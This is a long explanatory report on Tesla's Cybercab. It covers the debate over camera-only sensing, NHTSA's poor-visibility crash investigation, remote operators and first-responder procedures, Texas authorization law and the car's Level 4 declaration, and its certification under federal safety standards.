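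Musk's main safety argument is that conflicting readings from different sensors are more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. For example, a radar may pick up a strong echo from a metal sign over the road while the cameras show a clear lane. If the software follows the radar, the car brakes hard for no reason and may be hit from behind. If it ignores the radar, the radar is of little use. 试驾备忘录 added that Tesla developed its own precise radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and dropped it because it produced more noise than useful information.

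Supporters of mixed sensors reply that removing the radar ends the disagreement without showing which sensor was right. Software can instead weight each sensor according to when it tends to fail, relying less on radar under a metal sign and more in fog. Musk has apparently conceded part of this. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), summarizing reporting by Electrek, said that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk later agreed in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but said no good enough radar was available. The article countered that such radars are now common.

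How much radar and lidar can add to cameras depends on the conditions. Low sun can overwhelm a camera but has no effect on radar and little on lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark well beyond the reach of headlights. It works less well in fog, because the droplets scatter its laser beam much as they scatter visible light. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves and pass through fog and dust almost unhindered, but they give a coarse picture that can't show the color of a traffic light.

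If sensors fail for different reasons, one can also detect what another misses. Suppose that in strong glare the cameras miss a stopped car once in 1,000 times and a radar misses it once in 100. If those failures are independent, both miss it only once in 100,000 times. The benefit depends on what the software does when only one sensor detects an obstacle. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects one, it misses very little but brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect one, false alarms become rare, but it misses whatever either sensor misses. So Musk is right that a second sensor creates a hard choice. But a camera-only system requires a similar choice about how much certainty to require before braking, and it has less information about whether an obstacle is there.

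Tesla's supporters also point out that people drive with their eyes. That shows vision can be enough in good conditions, but people crash in fog and glare, and a driver dazzled by the sun can at least squint, lower the visor or lean to one side.

The driving record doesn't settle the dispute over lidar. By July 2026 Tesla's Model Y taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities, according to Internet Info Agency, so cameras alone are clearly enough for a lot of ordinary city driving. Waymo's much longer record shows that a system with lidar works, but Waymo also uses different software and better maps, and nobody has run its cars with the lidar removed. Some failures have little to do with the choice of sensor. According to Lambert, a driver said in August that a Tesla running v14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly hit a train. Lidar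 might have detected the train, but a car needs cameras to detect a flashing red light.

### NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation

The best evidence on the cameras' weakness in poor visibility comes from an investigation NHTSA opened in October 2024, after four crashes in which customers were using Full Self-Driving in those conditions. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It was examining the software's degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

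NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this system had failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had given no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred" (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led the company to report too few crashes.

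Forward radar is best at detecting vehicles ahead, so these crashes support the case for having it. They don't prove that the radar Tesla removed would have prevented them, because older car radars often filtered out stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

Tesla has tried to solve the problem in software. It began work on an improved detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare. An ordinary camera processes its raw measurements into a picture that looks good to people, losing detail in the brightest and darkest areas. Tesla's network would use the raw measurements instead. That should help when the raw data contains the detail, but software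 can't recover detail when the sun has completely saturated the sensor or dirt covers the lens. In March NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the feature.

That month the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the new stage covered 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla had already handed over an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and one of the requests was for everything connected with it. NHTSA considered the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, but has not made its contents public. Electrek, in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), took the request as a sign that the agency was now looking at Tesla's decision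 to drop radar.

NHTSA also asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which bear directly on the stopping-distance example. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test its detection system, and what trade-offs Tesla had made to reduce false alarms. A less sensitive system causes fewer needless slowdowns but misses more real problems. In 2024 Tesla had also made the warning less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA asked why. The agency also questioned 15 public statements, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

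The investigation formally covers only the supervised software in the Model S, 3, X and Y and the Cybertruck. But the Cybercab relies on the same kind of sensor, and a failure to notice bad visibility would be worse in a car with no driver. Tesla can keep its taxis off the road when fog is forecast, but low sun is harder to avoid because it comes on every clear evening. Tesla may have fixed the fault in the Cybercab's newer software, but it has published no test results showing this.

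Tesla had until August 12 to answer NHTSA's requests about detection distances, and it may ask the agency to keep those answers confidential. NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight other requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation appears to have still been open in early December, with no public sign of a recall.

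## Safety monitors, remote staff and rescuers

When a Cybercab's software can't handle a situation, nobody inside can take over steering. During the engineering tests, the Tesla employee in the car could probably only stop it. In the paid service, Tesla's staff can send the car guidance from an office or drive it slowly by remote control. If that fails, police or a tow crew have to move it. Much of this help depends on a working data link between the car and Tesla.

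### The monitor in the right-hand seat

Tesla hasn't said how the monitor in the test cars could stop them, but the production Cybercab can be stopped in several ways. EVwire, reporting on the tests as they began, listed the emergency-stop button, which signals the car to pull over. According to Tesla's emergency guide, issued three weeks before the company announced the tests, the car should also stop driving itself and park if someone unbuckles a seat belt or leaves a door open. Monitors may also have had a faster control that passengers don't normally see. Jalopnik reported that the hidden driving screen two riders filmed in September included a stop button.

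The first monitors in Tesla's Model Y taxis also sat on the right, and their main tool was a touchscreen button labeled "Stop in Lane". Teslarati described a monitor pressing it in 2025 when the car seemed to have trouble with a UPS truck parallel parking ahead. Tesla later moved the monitors behind the wheel, where they can steer and brake like any other driver. Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts Robotaxi safety monitor strategy in Austin with new service area* compared this change with Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, where the employee's hands are closer to the steering wheel.

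Stopping is less effective than steering at avoiding a collision because it often takes more room. At 45 mph, a car needs about 29 meters to stop on a dry road. A hard swerve, at half the acceleration of gravity, moves it two meters sideways in about 18 meters, enough to miss a stationary car. If the obstacle is 25 meters away and the next lane is clear, a driver who reacts at once can steer around it, but a monitor who can only brake will hit it at about 16 mph. Both distances leave out reaction time, which would probably be longer for a monitor who has to find a button on a screen.

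Stopping can also put the car in more danger, for example on a railroad crossing or just ahead of a truck. A safety monitor who had a steering wheel and pedals could drive it out of the way.

A safety monitor has the advantage of being in the car, where the stop button, seat belt and door should all work without a data link. But the Cybercab no longer had a monitor on board once it began carrying the public, since Tesla tells riders they can use both seats. Riders have the same button and door lever, but no training in when to use them.

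### From a blocked road to a call for help

Suppose a Cybercab turns onto a street closed by a burst water main. Barriers block both lanes ahead, and a van is close behind the car.

The ADS first has to recognize that it can't continue, which is harder than detecting the barriers. InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* described a Model Y that kept looping through a busy lot in Austin, looking for the exit. The monitor did nothing, so the passenger had to call support. The software may have treated each lap as normal driving, although the car was getting no closer to leaving the lot. In August 2026, Electrek described a Tesla taxi that mistakenly entered a right-turn lane and failed to reverse. It then tried to drive through an obstacle it had already stopped for.

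Once the ADS detects that it is stuck, it must stop safely. With barriers ahead and a van behind, it may have to stop in the lane, which protects the passengers from a collision with the barriers but blocks the street.

The next step is to contact remote staff, who can provide remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, they give information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. For example, a staff member might confirm that the street is closed and suggest turning around, while the ADS decides whether there is room and steers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks, which act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. In remote driving, the staff member steers and brakes the car directly.

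If the link fails before anyone answers, the car should still be able to stop safely. Aurora's trucks are meant to pull off the road without help, and a Tesla taxi with connection trouble should pull over too. Restarting is harder because only a Tesla representative can turn a car's self-driving mode back on once it is disabled, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which was written for the Model Y. If the Cybercab works the same way, a car that shuts down where there is no signal may have to wait until the signal returns or someone comes to fetch it.

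### What remote staff may do

Most of what the public knows about Tesla's remote staff comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Tesla replied in March that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported. Tesla said this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Tesla's reply predates the Cybercab's paid service, so the limits for that car may differ.

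*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compiles the companies' answers, which show how Tesla differs from Waymo and from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the staff.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
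| Waymo | Advise | Half in the United States, half overseas | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 overseas |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Delay matters more in remote driving because the operator sees where the car was, not where it is. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers about 20 feet at 45 mph but only 4.4 feet at 10 mph, and it goes farther while the operator's command travels back. Tesla's speed limit therefore removes much of the danger from delay, but operators can still make poor judgments. Electrek reported in July that a remote operator had hit a tree stump in Houston while trying to get a taxi out of a dead-end street.

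If the connection failed during remote driving, the car would have to detect the loss and brake by itself. At 10 mph, it could stop in about 12 feet if detection took half a second. Tesla has not published how long detection takes or whether the software can override a remote driver who is about to hit something.

Remote staff who can't drive the car can also cause trouble by giving it bad advice. Every company told Markey that its software would reject unsafe guidance. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

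Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time, according to TechSpot, for a fleet that Motor1 put at about 3,000 cars in February, or one person for roughly 43 cars. Markey's report gives no comparable number for Tesla. A ratio like Waymo's works only if few cars need help at once. If one car in ten stopped, 300 cars would be waiting for 70 people. A citywide emergency could cause this and might also damage the phone network. Teslarati's *Waymo scrutinized after self-driving taxis cause traffic jams during SF blackout* described how a San Francisco power cut left numerous Waymos standing at dark intersections until the company suspended service.

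None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene. Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. The companies replied that their vehicles can drive safely without it. A car can still meet the definition of Level 4 however often it requests help, as long as it stops safely by itself first and doesn't need a person's answer to avoid a crash. Frequency still matters to a city, because every request may leave a taxi standing in traffic.

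### What police, firefighters and tow crews do

Texas requires operators of driverless taxis to file a plan for first responders with the state police, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Under Tesla's plan for the Model Y, police can keep its taxis away from an incident by phoning in the location. Tesla then blocks its service within 1,000 feet for about an hour, or longer if asked.

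To pull over a Cybercab, police follow it with lights and sirens on. It should park at the first safe place and flash its hazard lights at about twice the normal speed to show that it has stopped driving itself, according to The Autopian. In a Model Y taxi, the front windows also open and a voice line connects the officer to Tesla.

A stationary Cybercab may still be ready to drive, and it makes little noise when it moves off. Tesla therefore gives crews four steps for keeping it still:

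1. Call Tesla and ask for the car to be immobilized.
2. "Cage" it by placing obstacles in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see them.
3. Put chocks against the wheels.
4. Open a door and prop it open.

Crews who can't reach Tesla should box the car in with obstacles before touching it. This relies on the software recognizing the obstacles, so it is less certain than the chocks, which physically block the wheels. None of the last three steps needs a data link, but Tesla wants crews to wait for its confirmation before doing much more.

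Firefighters disable the high-voltage system by cutting a low-voltage cable called the First Responder Loop in two places and removing the piece between the cuts so the ends can't touch. This isolates the high voltage inside the main battery, which stays charged. The main loop is under the hood. If the car has power, Tesla has to release the hood remotely. If the car has no power, the crew can open it with an external 48-volt supply, but not with a 12-volt jump pack. If the car has power but no connection to Tesla, neither method works, and Tesla sends a team. Firefighters who can't wait can cut through the trim behind the right seat to reach a second loop.

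A battery fire may take 3,000 to 8,000 gallons of water, several times what a fire engine usually carries, and crews have to watch the battery's temperature for at least 24 hours. The Cybercab's seat belts contain infrared webbing, which can look like a hot spot on a thermal camera. Much of the rest of the guide is similar to advice for other electric cars. A reader of The Autopian, who claimed to have worked at more than 100 crashes as a volunteer firefighter and medic, saw little in it that was specific to the Cybercab.

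The missing steering wheel matters most when someone has to move the car. An officer can get into a Model Y taxi and drive it away once Tesla has identified them through the car's camera. Tesla's staff first try to move a Cybercab remotely, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. If they can't, officers whose identification Tesla has checked may be able to use controls inside the car, presumably the touchscreen joystick. Pushing the car is the last resort before towing it.

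Without a link to the car, Tesla can't move it, and the identity check through the camera can't work. The officer may still be able to reach Tesla on their own phone, but Tesla couldn't give them control of the car. The car then has to be towed. The tow truck driver unscrews the front license plate to find the tow strap, winches the car onto a flatbed, and puts skates under the tires if the parking brake won't release. MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin* says that recovery for driverless fleets in general has to work during a network outage, when delays have worse consequences.

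Emergency responders save time when they know the procedure for a driverless car. San Antonio's police and fire departments have had training and quick-reference guidance on these cars, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) gives responders much the same ways to make contact as Tesla's plan, with a phone line and a two-way speaker on the doors.

### Stranded Cybercabs

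On September 5, 2026, in the first days of the paid service, a Tesla enthusiast posted a video of a Cybercab stopped in the middle of a road. Basenor's *Cybercab Stops Mid-Road in New Incident Video* (2026) reported that he thought the car should have pulled over, and that he had footage of a second Cybercab also stopped mid-road. Basenor did not determine the cause. It may have been a poor software decision, but a failed part or a passenger pulling the door lever could also stop a Cybercab in its lane.

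Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that another rider's 10-minute trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes because the car couldn't use highways. The car kept moving, but its operating limits caused the delay, and remote staff could not have fixed that by advising the car or driving it at 10 mph.

These cases are too few to show how often Cybercabs get stuck. The Texas Tribune reported that Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars of all makes between 2023 and March 2026, including collisions, blocked traffic and cars ignoring police directions. That March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in the city, according to Motor1. A car that takes ten minutes to recover may be only a nuisance on most days, but it could seriously delay an ambulance.

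At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The outlet is minor, but its account fits Tesla's letter to Markey and the Cybercab manual that Gizmodo described.

Private owners don't yet have a way to rescue a stuck Cybercab themselves. In *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, Levin quoted Musk as saying that Tesla hadn't finished the software an owner needs to "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Musk expected the software in "a week or two" and said Tesla wanted to be cautious about safety, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*.

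Tesla has not shown how the owners' tool will work. A joystick on the car's screen could work without a data link, as long as Tesla didn't have to unlock it remotely each time. But then anyone in the car, including a child, might be able to use it, so Tesla would need some other way to check who was driving.

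## Texas permission and Tesla's Level 4 declaration

Texas authorizes companies, which choose the cars they run. To carry passengers or goods without a human driver, a company signs a set of statements about its vehicles, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve any complete application. Tesla received its authorization in May 2026. The department did not have to inspect a Cybercab or decide whether a car can operate safely without a steering wheel.

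### The 2017 and 2025 laws

In 2017, Texas legislators passed Senate Bill 2205, which let a car drive itself on public roads with nobody inside. The car had to be registered, insured and able to obey traffic law, and it needed a recording device and a driving system that complied with federal law. Companies didn't need a permit. The law also stopped cities from setting their own rules, according to the City of Austin.

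When Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in June 2025, it did not need the state's permission to let the cars drive themselves. Three weeks earlier, the Texas Legislature had passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which would require authorization, by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 96 to 42 in the House. The bill became law on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's detailed rules took effect. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles began taking applications in April 2026, according to its announcement, *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Since May 28, 2026, running a commercial driverless vehicle without authorization has been a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

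The 2025 law also made the ADS itself the car's operator under traffic law while it is driving. Previously, the operator was the system's owner. Police now send any ticket to the company that holds the authorization, so if a Cybercab in the taxi service runs a red light, the ticket goes to Tesla Robotaxi LLC, the Tesla subsidiary that runs the service.

Those provisions apply only while the ADS is driving, so they don't settle who the operator is when a Tesla employee drives a stuck car remotely. TxDMV addressed part of this question when it adopted its rules. It wrote in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that a remote operator is not a "human driver", because the law uses that term only for a person in the vehicle.

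A private owner who uses a Cybercab only for personal trips needs no authorization, though the car must still meet the law's basic conditions. It is less clear whether a company needs authorization for testing. When Austin asked TxDMV, it replied that the answer depends on the facts. The question mattered little for the June engineering tests because Tesla already held an authorization.

Tesla also needs a license as a ride-hailing company, like Uber or Lyft. It got one in August 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025). Texas normally requires ride-hailing cars to have four doors, which would have ruled out the two-door Cybercab, but the 2025 law waived that requirement for automated vehicles.

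### What a company declares, and who checks it

An applicant gives its contact details and lists each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. The applicant or the manufacturer then signs a statement that every vehicle meets six conditions, which TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out:

1. It can comply with Texas traffic law.
2. It has a recording device.
3. Its ADS complies with federal law.
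4. It can reach a safe stop if the ADS fails.
5. It has a Texas title and registration.
6. It has enough liability insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police, a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. An authorization is free and does not expire.

TxDMV checks that the application is complete, and if it is, the law requires the department to approve it. The department can check titles and registrations against its own records, but the procedure includes no test of whether a car "can reach a safe stop", for example. When TxDMV consulted on its rules, one member of the public asked for driverless cars to take a driving test. Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history, and Austin wanted them to train local emergency crews before starting service. TxDMV rejected all three requests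 because legislators had not given it the power to impose such requirements.

Most checking therefore happens after the cars are on the road. State and local police enforce traffic law, while TxDMV handles complaints about cars that could seriously hurt someone. Austin can coordinate and prepare. City officials told Axios that they had been discussing the Cybercab with Tesla since 2024 and that Tesla had trained the city's emergency crews before the September launch (*Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat*, 2026).

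Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that the law produced the first official count of driverless fleets. But each company maintains its own list, adding and deleting cars as it likes, and has 30 days to report a new one. The list shows how many Cybercabs Tesla says it may operate, but it is a poor guide to how many are working, because a car can be listed without carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026), an article on a minor technology site, reported that Tesla added 285 Cybercabs on November 26 alone. Riders had seen only 518 of the 1,107 on the road.

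### Whether Texas approved a car without controls

According to several reports, Texas had approved the Cybercab. In May, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database, *Tesla Receives Approval to Deploy Fully Autonomous Robotaxis in Texas* (2026), described a "regulatory approval" that included the Cybercab. Tesla North wrote in *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) that the Texas framework "legally permits" driverless operation of vehicles designed without steering wheels or pedals.

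The department's account contradicts the first claim. A TxDMV spokesperson, Adam Shaivitz, told Axios about Tesla's authorization in September, and the site reported that TxDMV does not authorize particular vehicles. Tesla did not need the department's approval to add Cybercabs to its fleet and did not have to notify it beforehand. By then Tesla had put 45 Cybercabs on its list.

Austin had also wanted TxDMV to require companies to disclose when a vehicle has no manual controls, because police and fire crews need to know. The department replied that it had no authority to require this, and that a company doesn't have to report removing the controls from a vehicle either. TxDMV would learn from Tesla's application only that some of the company's cars were a model called the Cybercab.

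Tesla North's claim is closer to the truth. Texas law doesn't require a self-driving car to have a steering wheel or carry a driver. But it does require the car to comply with federal law, so NHTSA still decides whether the missing controls are legal.

A listing on the Texas Department of Public Safety's page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) caused similar confusion. The page at first listed a plan for "Tesla Robotaxi" but had no separate entry for the Cybercab. The vendor blog Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab First Responders Guide* (2026) reported that a Cybercab entry appeared on June 29 and took it to mean that the state had sanctioned the procedures. The page lists documents that companies have submitted. The law requires a company to provide a plan but has no provision for the state to approve it.

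### Tesla's Level 4 declaration

In late May, news reports announced that Tesla had "self-certified" its taxis as Level 4. The declaration was older than that, and Tesla made it in several documents:

| Date | Document | Vehicles | What Tesla declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2025 | Plan for emergency crews | Model Y taxis | "SAE Level 4 automated driving system" |
| April 27, 2026 | Updated plan, filed with the state | Model Y taxis | The same |
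| May 2026 | Application to TxDMV | Every car Tesla lists | Level 4 or 5, by implication |
| June 8, 2026 | Cybercab emergency guide | Cybercab | "an SAE level 4, two-seat autonomous vehicle" |

The declaration to TxDMV is only implied, because the rules don't require companies to state a level of automation. Austin wanted them to state one, and the department again replied that it lacked the authority. But the 2025 law defines an automated vehicle as one whose automated driving system is capable of Level 4 or Level 5, so a company that applies to run such vehicles is declaring that they reach at least Level 4.

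The date of Tesla's authorization is uncertain. Shaivitz gave it as May 24. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a private copy of the state's records, lists May 14, which is more likely because May 24 was a Sunday. Both dates are before the May 28 deadline.

Tesla wrote in its plan for emergency crews that a taxi driving itself "is designed to be capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task" without human input. The phrase "designed to be" is important because an SAE level reflects a system's design, not its test results. Tesla used the same sentence in August 2025, when every car in its Austin service still had an employee on board.

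Two Level 4 cars can therefore have very different crash rates. The Texas declaration goes slightly further than SAE's definition, because the company has to state that each car is *capable* of obeying traffic law and reaching a safe stop. If a car repeatedly failed to stop after its software could no longer drive, that would show the statement to be false. Stopping in the middle of the road, as a Cybercab did in September, wouldn't necessarily show this, because Texas defines a safe stop as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision, and doesn't require the car to leave the road.

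A Level 4 system also must have operating limits, and Tesla declared wide ones for its Model Y taxis. They cover all public roads, including freeways and rural roads, at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. They exclude flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. The service has sometimes been much narrower, for example when a Cybercab couldn't use highways. Tesla can change its limits without telling TxDMV, unless the change makes one of its signed statements or its emergency plan out of date.

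### Level 2 in customers' cars

Tesla has told regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 systems. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) and Quartz (2026) noted that Tesla never explained how it determined that its Texas fleet was Level 4. The Next Web asked whether the same vehicles could have different levels in different places.

Two Teslas with the same body and cameras can have different automation levels, because the level describes the system in use. The software in a customer's Model Y relies on an attentive driver, so it could have a different level from the taxi system even if the two shared nearly all their code. Levels differ even among Cybercabs. The test cars with a steering wheel and pedals operate at Level 2, according to Tesla documentation that Basenor described in June.

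Tesla has not explained what it changed when it removed the attentive driver, and that is still a problem. It does not need a test score to justify calling a system Level 4, but it could describe, for example, how the taxi software detects a blinded camera and what the car does next.

A Level 2 system is not an automated driving system under Texas law, so a customer using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) remains the driver and gets the ticket for any traffic violation. A Robotaxi passenger does not have that responsibility.

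Customers may not realize this if the product's name suggests that the car drives itself. California's motor vehicle department, which licenses Tesla as a manufacturer, accused the company of misleading advertising over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department adopted a judge's findings that Tesla had broken the rules, but put the suspension of Tesla's license on hold and gave the company 60 days to act on "Autopilot". Tesla avoided suspension by taking corrective action, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

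### When Texas can suspend permission

TxDMV can act against a dangerous vehicle, but the threshold is high and the procedure is slow. The department must determine that the vehicle is not in safe operating condition and endangers the public, meaning that it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV has said it is unlikely to act in less serious cases.

The department then sends the company a notice that presents its evidence and sets a reasonable period to fix the fault. If the company certifies in time that it has fixed the fault, and explains how, the department normally takes no further action. Otherwise, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization for that vehicle. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. The decision takes effect only after this process ends.

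If TxDMV allowed 14 days for repairs and Tesla did nothing except ask for a review on the last possible day, the car could stay in service for 34 days after the notice. Tesla could then ask for a hearing before the independent State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the office did not hold the hearing within 60 days of the final decision, Tesla would automatically get its permission back.

TxDMV can act much more quickly by requesting paperwork. It can ask a company at any time for an updated copy of its signed statement or vehicle details, due in five days unless the department agrees to an extension. If the company doesn't reply, TxDMV can suspend its authorization immediately, but must lift the suspension once the document arrives. When Dallas asked for a way to stop unsafe operators quickly, TxDMV pointed to this power and said it could use it when it suspected a safety problem. The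 power works against a company that can't truthfully sign the statement again, but a company that believes its cars are safe can avoid this kind of suspension by signing.

Complaints have so far led to little visible action. The state's records showed no closed complaints against Tesla on September 1, according to Platform Aeronaut. Austin had logged 10 incidents or complaints about Tesla's self-driving cars by early September 2026, seven of them safety concerns, Axios reported. One car had failed to yield at a crosswalk, and another had gone the wrong way down a street that was temporarily one-way. Either mistake could badly hurt someone, but it is harder to show that a particular car is *likely* to do so than to show that it broke a traffic rule.

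### If the Cybercab fails federal standards

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets the FMVSS. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the agency is asking, among other things, whether Tesla decided that some of the requirements don't apply to the car. If the agency finds that the Cybercab doesn't comply, Tesla would not automatically lose its Texas authorization, because the 2025 law doesn't provide for that.

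Texas law requires a self-driving vehicle to be "equipped with an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law", including the FMVSS. This probably means that the whole vehicle must comply, so a Cybercab that failed a federal standard could not legally drive itself on Texas roads, with or without passengers. Tesla could argue that only the driving system has to comply, and that a missing brake pedal is a fault in the rest of the car. But the FMVSS mostly cover the rest of the car, so there would be little reason to include them if the law applied only to the driving system. Axios also reports that the state requires companies to attest that their *vehicles* comply.

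TxDMV would still have to enforce this. The safety procedure is poorly suited to that, since a car can lack a required mirror without being likely to injure anyone. The five-day request is more suitable, because TxDMV could use it to ask Tesla to certify again that its vehicles comply with federal law, and suspend the authorization if Tesla didn't. A suspension would also affect the Model Y taxis, which operate under the same authorization. Tesla could protect them by removing the Cybercabs from its list and certifying the remaining cars.

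An NHTSA exemption would change the answer, because a car that lawfully uses one complies with federal law. Texas could not grant that exemption.

### California and other states

California gives permission in stages. A company needs one permit from the state's motor vehicle department to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Officials can therefore refuse to let a company move to the next stage, whereas in Texas they have to show that something is wrong after the service has begun. California's system is slower, and it delays companies even when their cars are safe. DK Law, a law firm, wrote in spring 2026 that Tesla's plans for the Cybercab did not include California at the time.

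Florida's and Arizona's rules are closer to those in Texas. Both states allow commercial driverless cars without testing them first, and Arizona also relies on a signed statement and a plan for the police. By the end of May, Tesla had filed for permits in Arizona, Nevada and Florida but had not begun paid driverless rides in any of them, according to The Next Web. By then, Tesla's plan for emergency crews had an Arizona appendix, which is listed in the company's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi*.

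Fortune reported that when the Cybercab entered service in September, Tesla was also running taxis in five other cities in Texas and Florida, using only conventional Teslas. A Model Y has the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that federal standards call for, so Tesla could take it to a new state without raising the question NHTSA is now asking about the Cybercab.

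## How Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it, although the car lacks the foot brake that one of them requires. Tesla has not publicly explained how the car can comply. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification on September 3, 2026, the day paid rides began, and had not announced a finding by early December.

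### The ban, the certificate and the label

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 bars anyone from selling a new vehicle unless it complies with all applicable FMVSS in force on its date of manufacture and its maker has certified that it does (49 U.S.C. 30112). The ban also covers offering a vehicle for sale, importing it and introducing it into interstate commerce, so Tesla probably can't avoid the ban by keeping its Cybercabs and selling rides instead.

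Under a separate section of the act (49 U.S.C. 30115), a maker may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. On a finished car, the certificate is a label that the maker attaches to the body. NHTSA asked for a photograph of the Cybercab's label in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), a list of questions that Tesla had to answer under oath.

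NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice interpreting the law that compliance and reasonable care are separate duties. If a faulty instrument leads a careful maker to certify a car that takes too long to stop, the maker may escape a fine, but it still has to recall the cars and fix them for free. A maker that certifies a car without checking it could be at fault even if the car turns out to comply.

A standard sets requirements and usually describes the tests NHTSA would run to check them. To certify the car, the maker can use other tests, computer simulation or engineering analysis, and NHTSA normally sees this evidence only if it asks.

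### Requirements and tests

The difference between a requirement and a test matters for the Cybercab because some standards mention a steering wheel only in the test. FMVSS 126, for example, requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. In NHTSA's test, a machine turns the steering wheel, which the Cybercab lacks, in a set pattern while instruments measure how fast the car rotates and how far it moves sideways.

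When Google was developing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, it asked NHTSA how the standards would apply. NHTSA (2016) replied that a maker could not certify a car unless the agency had some way of checking it. NHTSA withdrew that part of its reply in December 2020, and it now lets a maker certify a car that the agency can't test, as long as the maker has taken reasonable care to establish that the car performs as the standard requires. For FMVSS 126, Tesla could send the test's steering pattern to the car electronically, or test one of the Cybercabs it built with a steering wheel.

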